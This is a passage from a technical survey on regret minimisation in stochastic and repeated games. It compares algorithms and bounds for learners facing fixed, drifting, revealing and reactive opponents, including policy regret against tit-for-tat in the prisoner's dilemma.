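Suppose the opponent in the coin game picks heads with probability 0.7 at step 1 and with probability 0.4 in the good state. Tails then earns 0.6 in the good state, so heads at step 1 is worth 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42 and tails is worth 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18. The best reply is heads and then tails, which earns 0.42 per episode, above the minimax value of 0.25. Because the opponent's policy is fixed, the learner faces an MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is Markov. A benchmark with memory is therefore no harder to match here than a Markov one.

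When the opponent is fixed, single-agent methods keep external regret at order √K, the best possible rate, as Liu and colleagues note in their February 2026 paper. Their adaptive algorithm, whose regret bound depends on C and L, reaches the same rate without requiring advance knowledge that the opponent is fixed.

This reduction fails when a fixed opponent has memory, because its action then depends on more than the current step and state. One fix is to include the history in the state. If the opponent also looks at the previous state and the learner's previous action, a game with 5 states per step and 2 learner actions becomes an MDP with 50 states per step, and regret grows by a factor of about 3. If the opponent remembers a whole ten-step episode, the MDP needs about 5.6 billion states. Liu, Wang and Jin prove an exponential lower bound for such opponents, so no better fix works in general.

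A learner cannot rule out this kind of memory from its data. In the game with the code 3, 1, 4, the opponent plays "dark" every time until the learner completes the code, so until then the data are identical to those from a fixed Markov opponent that always plays "dark". The learner has no regret against the Markov opponent, because every policy earns 0, but its regret grows by 1 per episode against the opponent with memory. Comparing outcomes in the same state after different earlier actions would reveal an opponent whose memory often affects its play, but not one that reacts to only one of 2^(H−2) sequences.

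### An opponent that changes rarely or slowly

If the opponent's policy changes between episodes, the learner faces a sequence of MDPs. Research on non-stationary reinforcement learning asks how regret grows with the amount of change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use two measures:

- L is 1 plus the number of times the environment changes.
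- Δ is the total size of the changes. For each pair of consecutive episodes, it adds up over the steps the largest change in any reward and its transition probabilities.

Their method, MASTER, turns a single-agent algorithm for a fixed MDP into one for a changing MDP. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the game, its regret is of order

min{√(LK), Δ^(1/3)·K^(2/3) + √K},

and it needs to know neither L nor Δ. Simpler methods, which restart after a fixed period or use a sliding window, achieve at best L^(1/3)·K^(2/3), even when they know L.

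The bound is on dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode and is therefore at least as large as external regret. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent that switches once from rock to paper, L is 2, so a learner with this guarantee wins almost all K games when K is large and scores about twice as much as the best fixed action.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, keep external regret and measure only changes in the transitions. Rewards may change arbitrarily. Their measure is

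C_P = min over P′ of Σₖ Σ_h max over s, a of ‖Pₖ(· | h, s, a) − P′(· | h, s, a)‖₁,

where the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences between two distributions. It is the total distance of the episodes' transitions from the best single reference P′, and it is at most 2HK. Regret is of order √K + C_P. An opponent that often returns to its usual policy can therefore have a small C_P and a large L.

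The table compares the measures for four opponents in the coin game over a million episodes. Each opponent uses the same rule at both steps. The last two columns omit constants, logarithms and the size of the game. The largest possible total reward is a million.

| Opponent | L | Δ | C_P | Dynamic regret (Wei and Luo) | External regret (Jin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads for the first half, tails for the second | 2 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 1,000,000 |
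| heads, but tails in 1,000 scattered episodes | 2,001 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 44,700 | 3,000 |
| probability of heads falls evenly from 1 to 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 500,000 | 15,400 | 500,000 |
| heads and tails in alternate episodes | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, all three measures grow in proportion to K, and so do both bounds. A better proof could not avoid this. Dynamic regret is linear in the worst case even in a game with one state, because the benchmark has perfect foresight. External regret must be linear against the lock of Tian and colleagues until K is on the order of 2^H. The lock draws new labels for every episode, so C_P is about HK.

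The table leaves out large factors. The theorem of Jin and colleagues multiplies C_P by H·S⁴·A, where S counts the states of all steps together. This factor is 125 million in a game with 10 steps, 5 states per step and 2 actions. Even a total change of 1 therefore makes the bound larger than 10 million, the most anyone could earn in a million episodes.

Their algorithm scales up a loss that it observes in a rarely visited state, so a change in the same episode's transitions can badly distort the loss estimate. It doesn't know which episodes have such changes, but it has a budget C_P for their total. To correct for them, it adds the largest bonus that could be necessary each time, until the bonuses have used up the budget. A second algorithm avoids the need to know C_P by running several copies of the first with different guesses and learning which of them to follow.

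### Detecting a change from rewards

MASTER monitors the learner's own rewards for changes. Its base algorithm optimistically predicts how much reward the best policy can get, and MASTER restarts if the rewards fall well below these predictions.

The opposite change, when a bad policy becomes the best one, is harder to notice because the learner hardly ever tries that policy. MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the base algorithm at random times and with different lengths. The shortest running copy chooses the policy while the others pause. If a fresh copy earns much more than the old predictions allowed, MASTER restarts. If the base algorithm's average regret falls like 1/√K, MASTER runs around 32 copies of 1,024 episodes each in a block of about a million episodes, so these copies take up about 3% of the block.

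The thresholds in the two tests are too high for either test to trigger a restart at ordinary scales. Rewards in the tests lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between prediction and reward cannot exceed 1. For a million episodes and a 1% chance of failure, the threshold is at least 6.9 in the first test and 20 in the second. Neither test can trigger a restart until K exceeds 100 million. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) re-examines the tests and the regret bound that depends on them.

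Lower thresholds would not make every change detectable. In the simplified lock with hidden actions, the opponent can look the same as a fixed one that plays action 1 or 2 by a fair coin toss in every state and never allows a reward. Against either opponent, the learner sees coin-toss labels and earns 0 until it happens to play the secret string. With 40 steps, it will almost certainly not play that string in a million episodes. A test that rarely gives false alarms against the fixed opponent will therefore also rarely raise an alarm against the lock, where regret is almost a million.

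### A partner who adapts slowly

The other player can be a partner who receives the same reward as the learner, as in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019). One example is an autopilot and a driver who can override it. The driver's behavior changes as they get used to the system, and the autopilot has to adjust.

The learner knows the rules of the game and sees the partner's policy after each episode. The partner may adapt in any way, including in response to the learner, but only slowly. From one episode to the next, the absolute changes in its action probabilities in any state add up to at most order K^(−α), for some α > 0. The learner's regret is then of order

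K^max{1 − 3α/7, 1/4}.

The paper measures this regret in long-run average reward and assumes that play forgets its starting state at a steady rate.

With K = 1,000,000 and α = 1/2, the partner may change its probabilities by 0.001 per episode. At that rate, it can switch completely from one action to another every 2,000 episodes, or 500 times in all. The regret is still about 52,000, ignoring constants.

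In each state, the learner runs an algorithm similar to Hedge on recent episodes only. With a window of Γ episodes, the limited time to learn adds about K·Γ^(−3/4) to the regret, and outdated episodes add about K^(1−α)·Γ. These terms are equal at Γ = K^(4α/7), which is about 52 episodes in the example. The learner also averages the policies it would get from all window lengths up to Γ. This makes its own policy change gradually, which matters because a human partner might react badly to sudden changes.

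At α = 0 the partner may change its whole policy between episodes, and the parity problem makes sublinear regret computationally hard. The learner sees each policy, so it can measure how fast the partner has changed so far, but it can't know that the partner will keep changing slowly.

Low regret does not guarantee that the team does well, because the partner may be playing badly. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition called smoothness, which requires that, for any pair of policies, if the learner switched to its part of the best joint policy, the team would earn at least λ times the optimum minus μ times what it earns now. Low regret means that the learner already earns almost as much as it would after that switch. Over many long episodes, the team therefore earns at least about λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum.

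If each player who picks A adds 1/2 to the team's reward, λ = 1/2 and μ = 0 satisfy the condition, so the team gets at least half the optimum. In the earlier team game, two players earn 1 if both pick A, 0.1 if both pick B and 0 otherwise. When the partner picks B, the learner earns nothing by switching to A, so λ must be 0. The condition then guarantees nothing, and the players may stay at B.

### An opponent that affects only rewards

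In some games the opponent's action changes the learner's reward but not the next state. Every learner policy μ then has a fixed probability q(h, s, a) of visiting each state and taking each action. If the opponent's policy in episode k gives average rewards rₖ, the value of μ is

V(μ, νₖ) = Σ q(h, s, a) · rₖ(h, s, a),

summed over steps, states and actions. Adding up over the episodes leaves q unchanged and replaces rₖ with the total reward at each pair. The best Markov policy in hindsight is therefore the best policy of one ordinary MDP with averaged rewards, and backward induction finds it quickly.

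This rules out the constructions that made learning hard against Markov benchmarks. The lock, the secret codes and the 3-SAT game all require an opponent that picks the next state. In the parity game, the opponent's bits determine whether the running parity flips.

It also removes the need for a weight on each of 2^50 policies, because the learner can keep a single list of visit probabilities and improve it by solving an optimization problem of polynomial size. But the transitions are still unknown, and the learner observes losses only along its own path. To correct for this partial feedback, it would ideally divide each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and taking that action, but this probability depends on the unknown transitions.

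One solution is to wait. If a policy visits a pair with probability 0.02, the next visit takes 50 episodes on average. Counting an observed loss of 0.6 once per episode until then adds 30 on average, which equals 0.6/0.02. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, refine this idea of earlier work by counting each loss with a weight that shrinks over later episodes. Their regret is, with high probability and up to logarithms, of order

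H√(SAK),

with S counting the states of all steps together. This matches the lower bound, which holds even if rewards never change. Zhang (2026), in *B²OMD*, proves the same rate for expected regret with an efficient algorithm that keeps its policy fixed for blocks of episodes. If the learner knows the transitions, the optimal rate is √(HSAK).

In the game with 10 steps, 5 states per step and 2 actions, these rates are about 0.1 and 0.03 per episode after a million episodes. Li and Tsuchiya's bound also has a term that does not grow with K but is about 58 billion in this game for a 1% chance of failure, leaving aside a constant. The bound therefore exceeds the total possible reward until K passes 6 billion. Both papers assume that the opponent fixes the rewards of all episodes in advance, so it can't react to the learner.

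The guarantee holds only for regret against Markov policies. The one-state game in which the opponent writes a new list of coin tosses for every episode also satisfies the restriction, and regret against general policies is exponential in that game.

A learner that knows the rules can check whether they satisfy this restriction, and nothing the opponent does later can violate it. If the learner must rely on data, it fails on the lock again, because the lock's random labels make the transitions look fixed and unaffected by anyone's actions. Seeing the opponent's actions helps only with the actions the opponent has already played.

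Schlisselberg and colleagues study a middle case, in which an adversary controls the transitions at only Λ of the H steps. The corruption measure C_P can be linear in K even if Λ = 1, as the coin game shows. They instead condition on the outcomes of the adversarial steps. Given those outcomes, a policy reaches a state with the same probability in every episode, so the learner can optimize this probability and only has to estimate the opponent's part.

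If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, regret against Markov policies is of order H√(S³·A^(Λ+1)·K), with S counted per step. With 40 steps, 5 states per step, 2 actions and Λ = 2, this is about 1.3 per episode after a million episodes, out of a possible 40. The bound is exponential in Λ instead of H. A learner that doesn't know which steps are adversarial can still get sublinear regret, of order K^(2/3).

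### An opponent that reveals its policy

Under the fourth restriction, the opponent can play anything but reveals its whole policy νₖ after each episode.

In the coin game, suppose the opponent reveals that it picks heads with probability 0.9 at step 1 and 0.2 in the good state. The learner can then compute the expected reward of all four deterministic policies: 0.18 for heads twice, 0.72 for heads then tails, 0.02 for tails then heads, and 0.08 for tails twice. This works even if the learner failed to match at step 1 and never saw the good state in that episode. Only the rules of the game remain unknown, and the learner can estimate them from all episodes because they never change.

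Liu, Wang and Jin turn this into an algorithm called OP-EXP3, which keeps a weight for every policy in the benchmark:

1. The learner draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and plays it for one episode.
2. The opponent reveals νₖ.
3. For every benchmark policy μ, the learner estimates V(μ, νₖ) by working backwards through the estimated rules. It adds a bonus of order H√(S/n) wherever it has seen a combination of state and actions only n times, and caps the estimate at the largest possible reward.
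4. It multiplies the weight of μ by the exponential of a small step size times this estimate, as Hedge does.

The bonuses make the estimates optimistic. A policy that leads to unfamiliar parts of the game looks good, so the learner tries it and either earns a high reward or collects the missing data. Regret has two parts. Hedge's regret on the estimates is of order H√(K ln N) for N benchmark policies. The other part is the amount by which the estimates exceed the learner's real rewards, which depends only on the bonuses along its own paths. If the benchmark contains all deterministic Markov policies, the total is of order

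√(H⁴S²ABK),

up to logarithms, even if the opponent has a memory. With H = 10, S = 5, A = B = 2 and a million episodes, this is about 1 per episode out of 10. Hedge's part is only about 0.06, so almost all of the bound comes from learning the rules.

*Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) extends the √K rate to games with too many states for a table, where the learner estimates values with a class of functions. It also turns problems with constraints on the learner into games against a fictitious opponent. Assuming that the opponent reveals its policy is not restrictive there, because the opponent is part of the algorithm.

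### Counting the opponent's policies

OP-EXP3 can't use all general policies as its benchmark because there are too many, but an adaptive version can when the opponent uses few policies. The total reward of any learner policy depends only on how often the opponent played each of its policies. So the best general policy in hindsight is a best reply to the mixture of the opponent's policies, weighted by frequency. The learner therefore needs only one best reply for each mixture on a fine grid. If the opponent has used M policies, the grid has roughly K^M points, and Hedge's regret depends on that number only through its logarithm, M ln K.

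Whenever the opponent reveals a new policy, or the number of visits to some entry has doubled, the learner recomputes its set of best replies and restarts the weights. The regret against all general policies is then of order

√((S²ABH² + M·SABH + M²)·H²·K),

again up to logarithms. The last term is M·H·√K, so regret stays sublinear as long as M grows more slowly than √K. In the example above with a million episodes, the bound is about 1.1 per episode for 10 policies and 2 for 100. For 1,000 policies it exceeds the largest possible reward. The opponent that writes a new list of coin tosses for each episode soon breaks the condition, because in a long game almost every list is new.

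These algorithms are too slow to use. In the ten-step game, OP-EXP3 must evaluate 2^50 policies after every episode, which takes 13 days at a billion policies per second. For 10 opponent policies and a million episodes, the adaptive version needs a grid of more than 10^50 mixtures, and each mixture requires a best reply that may itself be hard to compute. Achieving low regret is NP-hard even when the opponent reveals its policy, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

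The condition on M is the easiest of these restrictions to check, because the learner can count the policies as the opponent reveals them. The bound holds after any number of episodes, using the count so far. It is harder to check whether the opponent follows the policies it reveals. If the learner also sees the opponent's actions, it can compare them with the stated probabilities, and it would soon detect an opponent that claims to pick heads 90% of the time but does so half the time. But this works only in states that the learner visits. If the opponent falsely announces that the learner can earn nothing in some state, the learner has little reason to go there, so it collects little of the data that would expose the lie.

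## Opponents who react to the learner

An opponent that reveals its policy after each episode may have chosen that policy in response to the learner's. External regret does not account for such responses, so a poor policy can look good by that measure.

### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the learner's previous move. The table shows two learners over 100 rounds.

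| Learner | Tit-for-tat's moves | Learner earns | Best fixed action against those moves | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always defects | cooperates once, then defects | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| always cooperates | always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

Defecting earns more than cooperating against any given move, so a learner that always defects has no external regret. But against tit-for-tat, it earns 196 less than it would by always cooperating, because tit-for-tat would then have cooperated too. This difference is the learner's policy regret.

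Low external regret guarantees a poor result in this game. Each time the learner cooperates, it earns at least 1 less than it would by defecting against the same move, so its external regret is at least the number of times it cooperates. Over 10,000 rounds with these payoffs, Hedge's external regret is at most about 295. On average, Hedge therefore cooperates at most about 295 times, tit-for-tat cooperates at most about 296 times, and Hedge earns at most about 11,200, compared with 30,000 for always cooperating.

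### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret for games with one state, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended it to stochastic games. The opponent has a response rule fₖ for each episode and plays νₖ = fₖ(μ₁, …, μₖ), where μ₁, …, μₖ are the learner's policies so far. Then

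Policy regret = (max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, fₖ(μ, …, μ))) − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ).

External regret has V(μ, νₖ) in the first sum instead. The two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner.

The difference between external and policy regret also depends on where episodes begin and end. If the 100 rounds form a single episode, the opponent's policy is tit-for-tat, and V(μ, ν) already includes its reactions. The best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, for a total of 302, so always defecting has an external regret of 198 per episode. Policy regret is needed only when the opponent's choice of policy depends on the learner's current or earlier policies.

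Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even lower its external regret by provoking the opponent. Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the opponent gives every action the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this action has almost no external regret, but it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

No algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. For any algorithm, an opponent can work out which action the learner is most likely to play in round 1. If the learner plays that action, the opponent sets the loss to 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does then, and otherwise sets it to 0. With two actions, the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000, while the external regret is 0.

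If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a batch of rounds and learn from the batch averages. Against tit-for-tat, 100 cooperations in a row earn at least 297 and 100 defections at most 104, so the learner soon finds that cooperating earns more. Longer batches waste fewer rounds on the opponent's adjustment but leave the learner fewer decisions. For K = 1,000,000 and m = 1, batches of 100 balance the two losses at about 10,000 each, ignoring constants. With the batch length chosen this way, policy regret grows like K^(2/3), which is the best possible rate for bandits.

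*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret and low external regret are incompatible against some opponents. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner with low policy regret must cooperate in most rounds and therefore has high external regret. The conflict disappears if both players run stable low-regret algorithms, whose choices hardly depend on the last few rounds. Hedge is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because a single move can reverse what it does next. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting. Neither has much policy regret over a short memory, because the other would hardly have responded to a few rounds of cooperation.

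### Three obstacles in stochastic games

In the model of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, the opponent sees the learner's policy for the current episode before choosing its own. The learner sees the opponent's actions, and both players use Markov policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's first three theorems show what makes learning infeasible.

**Unlimited memory.** The opponent can punish the learner forever for its first policy, as in a game with one state, so policy regret is linear in K. In the printed proof, the opponent punishes one particular policy, which a learner that picks its first policy at random from 2^50 policies would almost certainly avoid. If the opponent instead punishes the learner's most likely action in the first state, the probability of punishment is at least 1/A.

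An opponent without memory can still be too hard to learn against if its response rule changes between episodes. The proof uses an opponent that secretly draws one of L Markov policies before each episode, which Liu, Wang and Jin had already shown to be hard. This opponent ignores the learner, so the learner's policy regret equals its external regret. The lower bound is of order √((SA/L)^L · K), where K is the number of episodes and S and A are the numbers of states and actions in the simulated latent MDP. When L = S, the bound becomes √(A^L · K), which is exponential in L.

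Suppose the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on the learner's current policy. If the learner plays a particular policy μ*, which it doesn't know in advance, the opponent's last action gives a reward of 1. If the learner plays any other policy, that action gives 0. The learner can only try policies one by one, so its regret is at least of order min{K, A^(HS)} when it chooses among all deterministic Markov policies. The number of these policies grows exponentially with HS, and with H = 10, S = 5 and A = 2 there are 2^50 of them.

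In that game, play passes through the same 10 states whatever the players do, so only 10 of the policy's 50 entries affect the learner's actions. But the opponent's rule depends on all 50. An opponent that saw only the learner's actions could distinguish at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Much of the theorem's strength therefore comes from letting the opponent see the policy's entries for states the learner never visits.

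Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode would not help the learner, because the opponent's reply to one of the learner's policies gives no information about its reply to another.

### Consistent opponents

To rule out such arbitrary replies, Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the opponent to be consistent. Let an opponent with memory m play νₖ = f(μₖ₋ₘ₊₁, …, μₖ) for a fixed rule f. It is consistent if, for any two lists of policies μ¹, …, μᵐ and λ¹, …, λᵐ and every step h and state s,

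μⁱ(· | h, s) = λⁱ(· | h, s) for all i implies f(μ¹, …, μᵐ)(· | h, s) = f(λ¹, …, λᵐ)(· | h, s).

In other words, the opponent's play in a state depends only on how the learner's last m policies play in that same state.

A state-by-state version of tit-for-tat satisfies the condition. In every state, the opponent picks the action that the learner's previous policy would have picked there. The opponent's memory is m = 2 because the count includes the learner's current policy.

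An opponent that plans ahead can violate it. Suppose that at step 1 the opponent sends the learner to a red or a blue room, and at step 2 the learner earns 1 for playing heads and 0 for playing tails. To keep the learner's reward low, the opponent chooses blue against the policy "heads in red, tails in blue" and red against "tails in red, heads in blue". The opponent therefore acts differently at step 1 against two policies that are identical at that step.

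Playing optimally against a known strategy does not always require consistency, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that it does and that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent. The example with the two rooms shows that the opponent's best action now can depend on what the learner will do later. This matters little in zero-sum games. If the opponent always plays a best reply to the learner's policy, policy regret against all Markov policies equals Nash-value regret, which the algorithms of Tian and colleagues keep low. In general-sum games, an opponent that maximises its own reward can be just as far-sighted as the one in the example, and the positive results below do not cover that case.

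### Two algorithms and their bounds

If the learner uses deterministic policies and m = 1, a consistent opponent has only one action distribution for each step, state and learner action. That makes 100 distributions in the ten-step example instead of a separate reply to each of 2^50 policies. OPO-OMLE, the first algorithm of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, learns them as follows:

1. For each step, state and own action, it keeps every opponent distribution that explains the observed actions almost as well as the best-fitting one.
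2. It estimates the transitions from past episodes and adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely seen.
3. It computes an optimistic value for every deterministic policy, using the most favourable distributions it has kept, and plays the policy with the highest value.

Its policy regret is of order √(H⁵SA²BK) + H³S²AB if the family of possible opponent distributions is simple enough. With H = 10, S = 5, A = B = 2 and a million episodes, this is about 2.1 per episode out of a possible 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

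OPO-OMLE may change its policy in every episode. An opponent with a longer memory would then keep responding to a mixture of old and new policies, and the learner would never see its response to any single policy. The second algorithm, APE-OVE, therefore changes policy rarely. In each phase, it looks for policies that are likely to reach each combination of step, state and actions. It plays each of these policies for m − 1 episodes without recording data, to let the opponent adjust, and then for many more episodes to collect data. At the end of the phase, it discards policies whose estimated value is clearly below the best. The number of phases grows only as log log K.

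For large K, the regret of APE-OVE is of order

(m − 1)H²SAB + √(H³SAB) · (SAB(H + √S) + H²) · √(K/d*).

Here d*, the minimum visitation probability, is the smallest positive probability with which any of the learner's policies reaches any combination of step, state and learner action, given the opponent's reply to that policy. A policy that can reach a combination does so at least N·d* times on average in N episodes, so the learner can estimate the opponent's reply there with an error of about 1/√(N·d*).

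In the ten-step example, the bound falls below the largest possible reward only after about 24 million/d* episodes. If chance leads to some state once in a million episodes, this takes 24 trillion episodes, even though that state can change the average reward by at most 0.00001.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on d* is necessary but could not prove or disprove it. They also leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists; their own algorithms search through all A^(HS) policies.

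### A consistent opponent as a fixed MDP

Both questions have an answer if the learner and the benchmark use only deterministic policies, as the two theorems assume. Once the learner has played the same policy for m episodes, a consistent opponent's action distribution in a state depends only on the learner's action there. Averaging over the opponent's actions, as in an induced MDP, therefore gives the same transitions and rewards for every learner policy, so the learner faces one fixed MDP. The best policy in this MDP is also the benchmark for policy regret, except possibly in the first m − 1 episodes.

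For m = 1, a standard single-agent algorithm is therefore enough. Its regret is of order √(H³SAK), or about 0.1 per episode in the example, and it does not need to see the opponent's actions. For larger m, the learner can use a single-agent algorithm that changes its policy only when the number of visits to some combination of step, state and action has doubled. Such an algorithm changes its policy at most about 2,000 times in a million episodes. If the learner discards the first m − 1 episodes after each change, it loses about 8,000 episodes, or 0.8% of the total, when m = 5. The regret bound does not contain d*, and backward induction computes each new policy quickly.

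However, the restriction to deterministic policies is a limitation, because randomising can raise the hindsight maximum when the opponent reacts, although it never does so in external regret. In the matching game, if the opponent sees the learner's policy and picks whichever side the learner is less likely to pick, every deterministic policy earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 1/2.

If the learner may randomise, each mixture of actions behaves like a separate action in the MDP, and there are infinitely many mixtures. A consistent opponent can reply to 50% heads and 51% heads in unrelated ways. It could reward only one secret probability of heads, which the learner would almost certainly never find.

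### Smooth replies and hidden states

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. The opponent predicts the learner's next action from its own history, assuming a fixed reference policy for itself. If a change in the learner's recent policies changes these predictions by at most d, the opponent's reply changes by at most L·d, measured as a sum of absolute differences. For example, if L = 1 and the learner moves from 50% to 51% heads in a state that both players see, the opponent may shift its own probabilities there by at most one percentage point.

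When both players see the state and the learner's policies are Markov, smoothness implies consistency, so it excludes the opponent that plans ahead in the two-room game. Arora reports that Sang and Nguyen-Tang found an example in which sublinear policy regret is impossible without a condition of this kind, even though the opponent has a short memory and follows a fixed rule.

Arora's model also allows both players to see only partial information about the state, provided that short sequences of observations reveal enough about it. In each epoch, the algorithm plays the policy that looks most promising under any model that fits the data. The maximum epoch length grows from one epoch to the next, but an epoch ends early if new data don't fit the chosen model. This early stopping is essential because, with a fixed schedule, a single bad choice can last for a constant fraction of all episodes,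 and the regret can reach K/4.

The regret is of order √(d_E·K) for a game of fixed size and a fixed memory m, which matches a lower bound. d_E measures roughly how often a model that fits all past data can still be badly wrong about a new policy. The proof assumes that every trajectory has some minimum probability under every model, so rare events still affect the constants. The algorithm is not guaranteed to run fast, and planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even when the learner knows the model. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) uses a related complexity measure to get √K policy regret in games with too many states to list in a table.

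### Opponents who respond to the history of play

All these results describe the opponent as reacting to the learner's policies. A real opponent usually sees only actions, and it also remembers its own. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, study this case in games with one state. In round k, the learner has a strategy πₖ and the opponent a strategy σₖ, each of which maps the history of both players' actions to action probabilities. Write J(π, σ) for the learner's expected total reward over all K rounds. Then

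Repeated policy regret = (max over π′ of J(π′, σ)) − J(π, σ),

where π′ ranges over an allowed set of strategy sequences. The opponent's strategies σ stay the same in both terms, but its moves may differ because the histories differ. If both players use tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each earns 300. The best alternative earns 302 by defecting in the last round, so the repeated policy regret is only 2, compared with an external regret of 200.

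Liu and colleagues prove that the regret can be linear unless three restrictions hold:

- The alternative strategy π′ must not change too much over time. Otherwise it could guess every toss in a game where the opponent picks, in each round, the side the learner is less likely to guess.
- The alternative must not remember the whole history. A strategy that never changes could otherwise count the rounds and follow a prepared list of guesses.
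- The opponent must not remember everything either.

Sublinear regret can be impossible even against an opponent that remembers only one round, if that memory includes the opponent's own action. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates in round 1 and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects once, this opponent defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next. Until the learner defects, it behaves exactly like an opponent that always cooperates. A learner that never defects loses 2 per round against the unconditional cooperator, and one that defects early to test the opponent loses 2 per round against the conditional cooperator. Any learner's expected regret is therefore close to K/2 or more against one of the two.

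In the model of Nguyen-Tang and Arora, the opponent's reply depends only on the learner's policies from the last m episodes, so the opponent cannot keep punishing a defection once m episodes have passed.

### How forgetful the opponent must be

Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past rounds on the opponent to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last n rounds, the opponent's probabilities of playing any given action may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(n+1)), for some γ < 1. Under this condition and the limit on π′, they achieve sublinear regret with an algorithm that must solve a difficult non-convex optimisation problem.

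A more practical algorithm takes simple gradient steps, but it only controls a weaker regret, the sum of the gains from changing the strategy in one round at a time. For two players, its theorem assumes γ ≤ 1/8, which lets the opponent react only slightly. Setting n = 0 shows that an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.9 after one history must cooperate with probability between about 0.886 and 0.913 after every other history. Tit-for-tat violates the condition for every γ < 1.

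The third algorithm allows much stronger reactions. It assumes that each player remembers only the last M rounds, gives every action some minimum probability, and changes its strategy slowly. A tit-for-tat player that makes the wrong move 5% of the time qualifies. So does the grudge-holder if it errs equally often, because a learner that keeps cooperating then regains the grudge-holder's cooperation after about 20 rounds on average. The average repeated policy regret falls below any ε > 0 after a number of rounds of order Δ/ε⁴, ignoring factors that depend on M and the size of the game. Here Δ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and of π′. The algorithm needs the opponents' full strategies as input after each round, not just their moves.

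If every player achieves low repeated policy regret in this class, repeating their strategies forever gives an approximate Nash equilibrium in which players can deviate only to strategies that change slowly. This holds even from histories that the players would not normally reach, and the equilibrium can be cooperative. Liu and colleagues tested the gradient method on the stag hunt, a game where both players get 1 if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 if each hunts a hare. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with memories of one, two and three rounds, they found that minimising the weaker regret can lead the players to the better equilibrium.

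### Adding states

Liu and colleagues analyse the third algorithm by turning the repeated game into a stochastic game whose state is the list of the last M rounds. The prisoner's dilemma with M = 3 gives 4³ = 64 states. If the original game already has 5 states, the list must include them too, which raises the number of states to 5 · 20³ = 40,000.

The lower bounds carry over to stochastic games because a repeated game is a stochastic game with one state. The positive result does not carry over, because its proof relies on any list of M rounds being able to occur again when all players keep trying every action, so that an early mistake loses its influence. In a stochastic game, a mistake can have permanent effects even if the opponent has no memory. For example, the opponent could respond to the learner's first defection by moving the game to a dead state, from which no action leads back.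 Games without episodes therefore also need an assumption that excludes such traps, like the one that Wei, Hong and Lu make.

Dividing play into episodes removes the traps. If the opponent reacts only to the last M steps of an episode and its strategy drifts slowly between episodes, methods for MDPs that change over time, such as MASTER, apply once the state includes those M steps. However, their guarantee takes the drift as given. When the learner's own policies cause the drift, the learner may do well against every strategy it meets and still steer the opponent towards strategies that are worse for the learner, as Hedge does against tit-for-tat.
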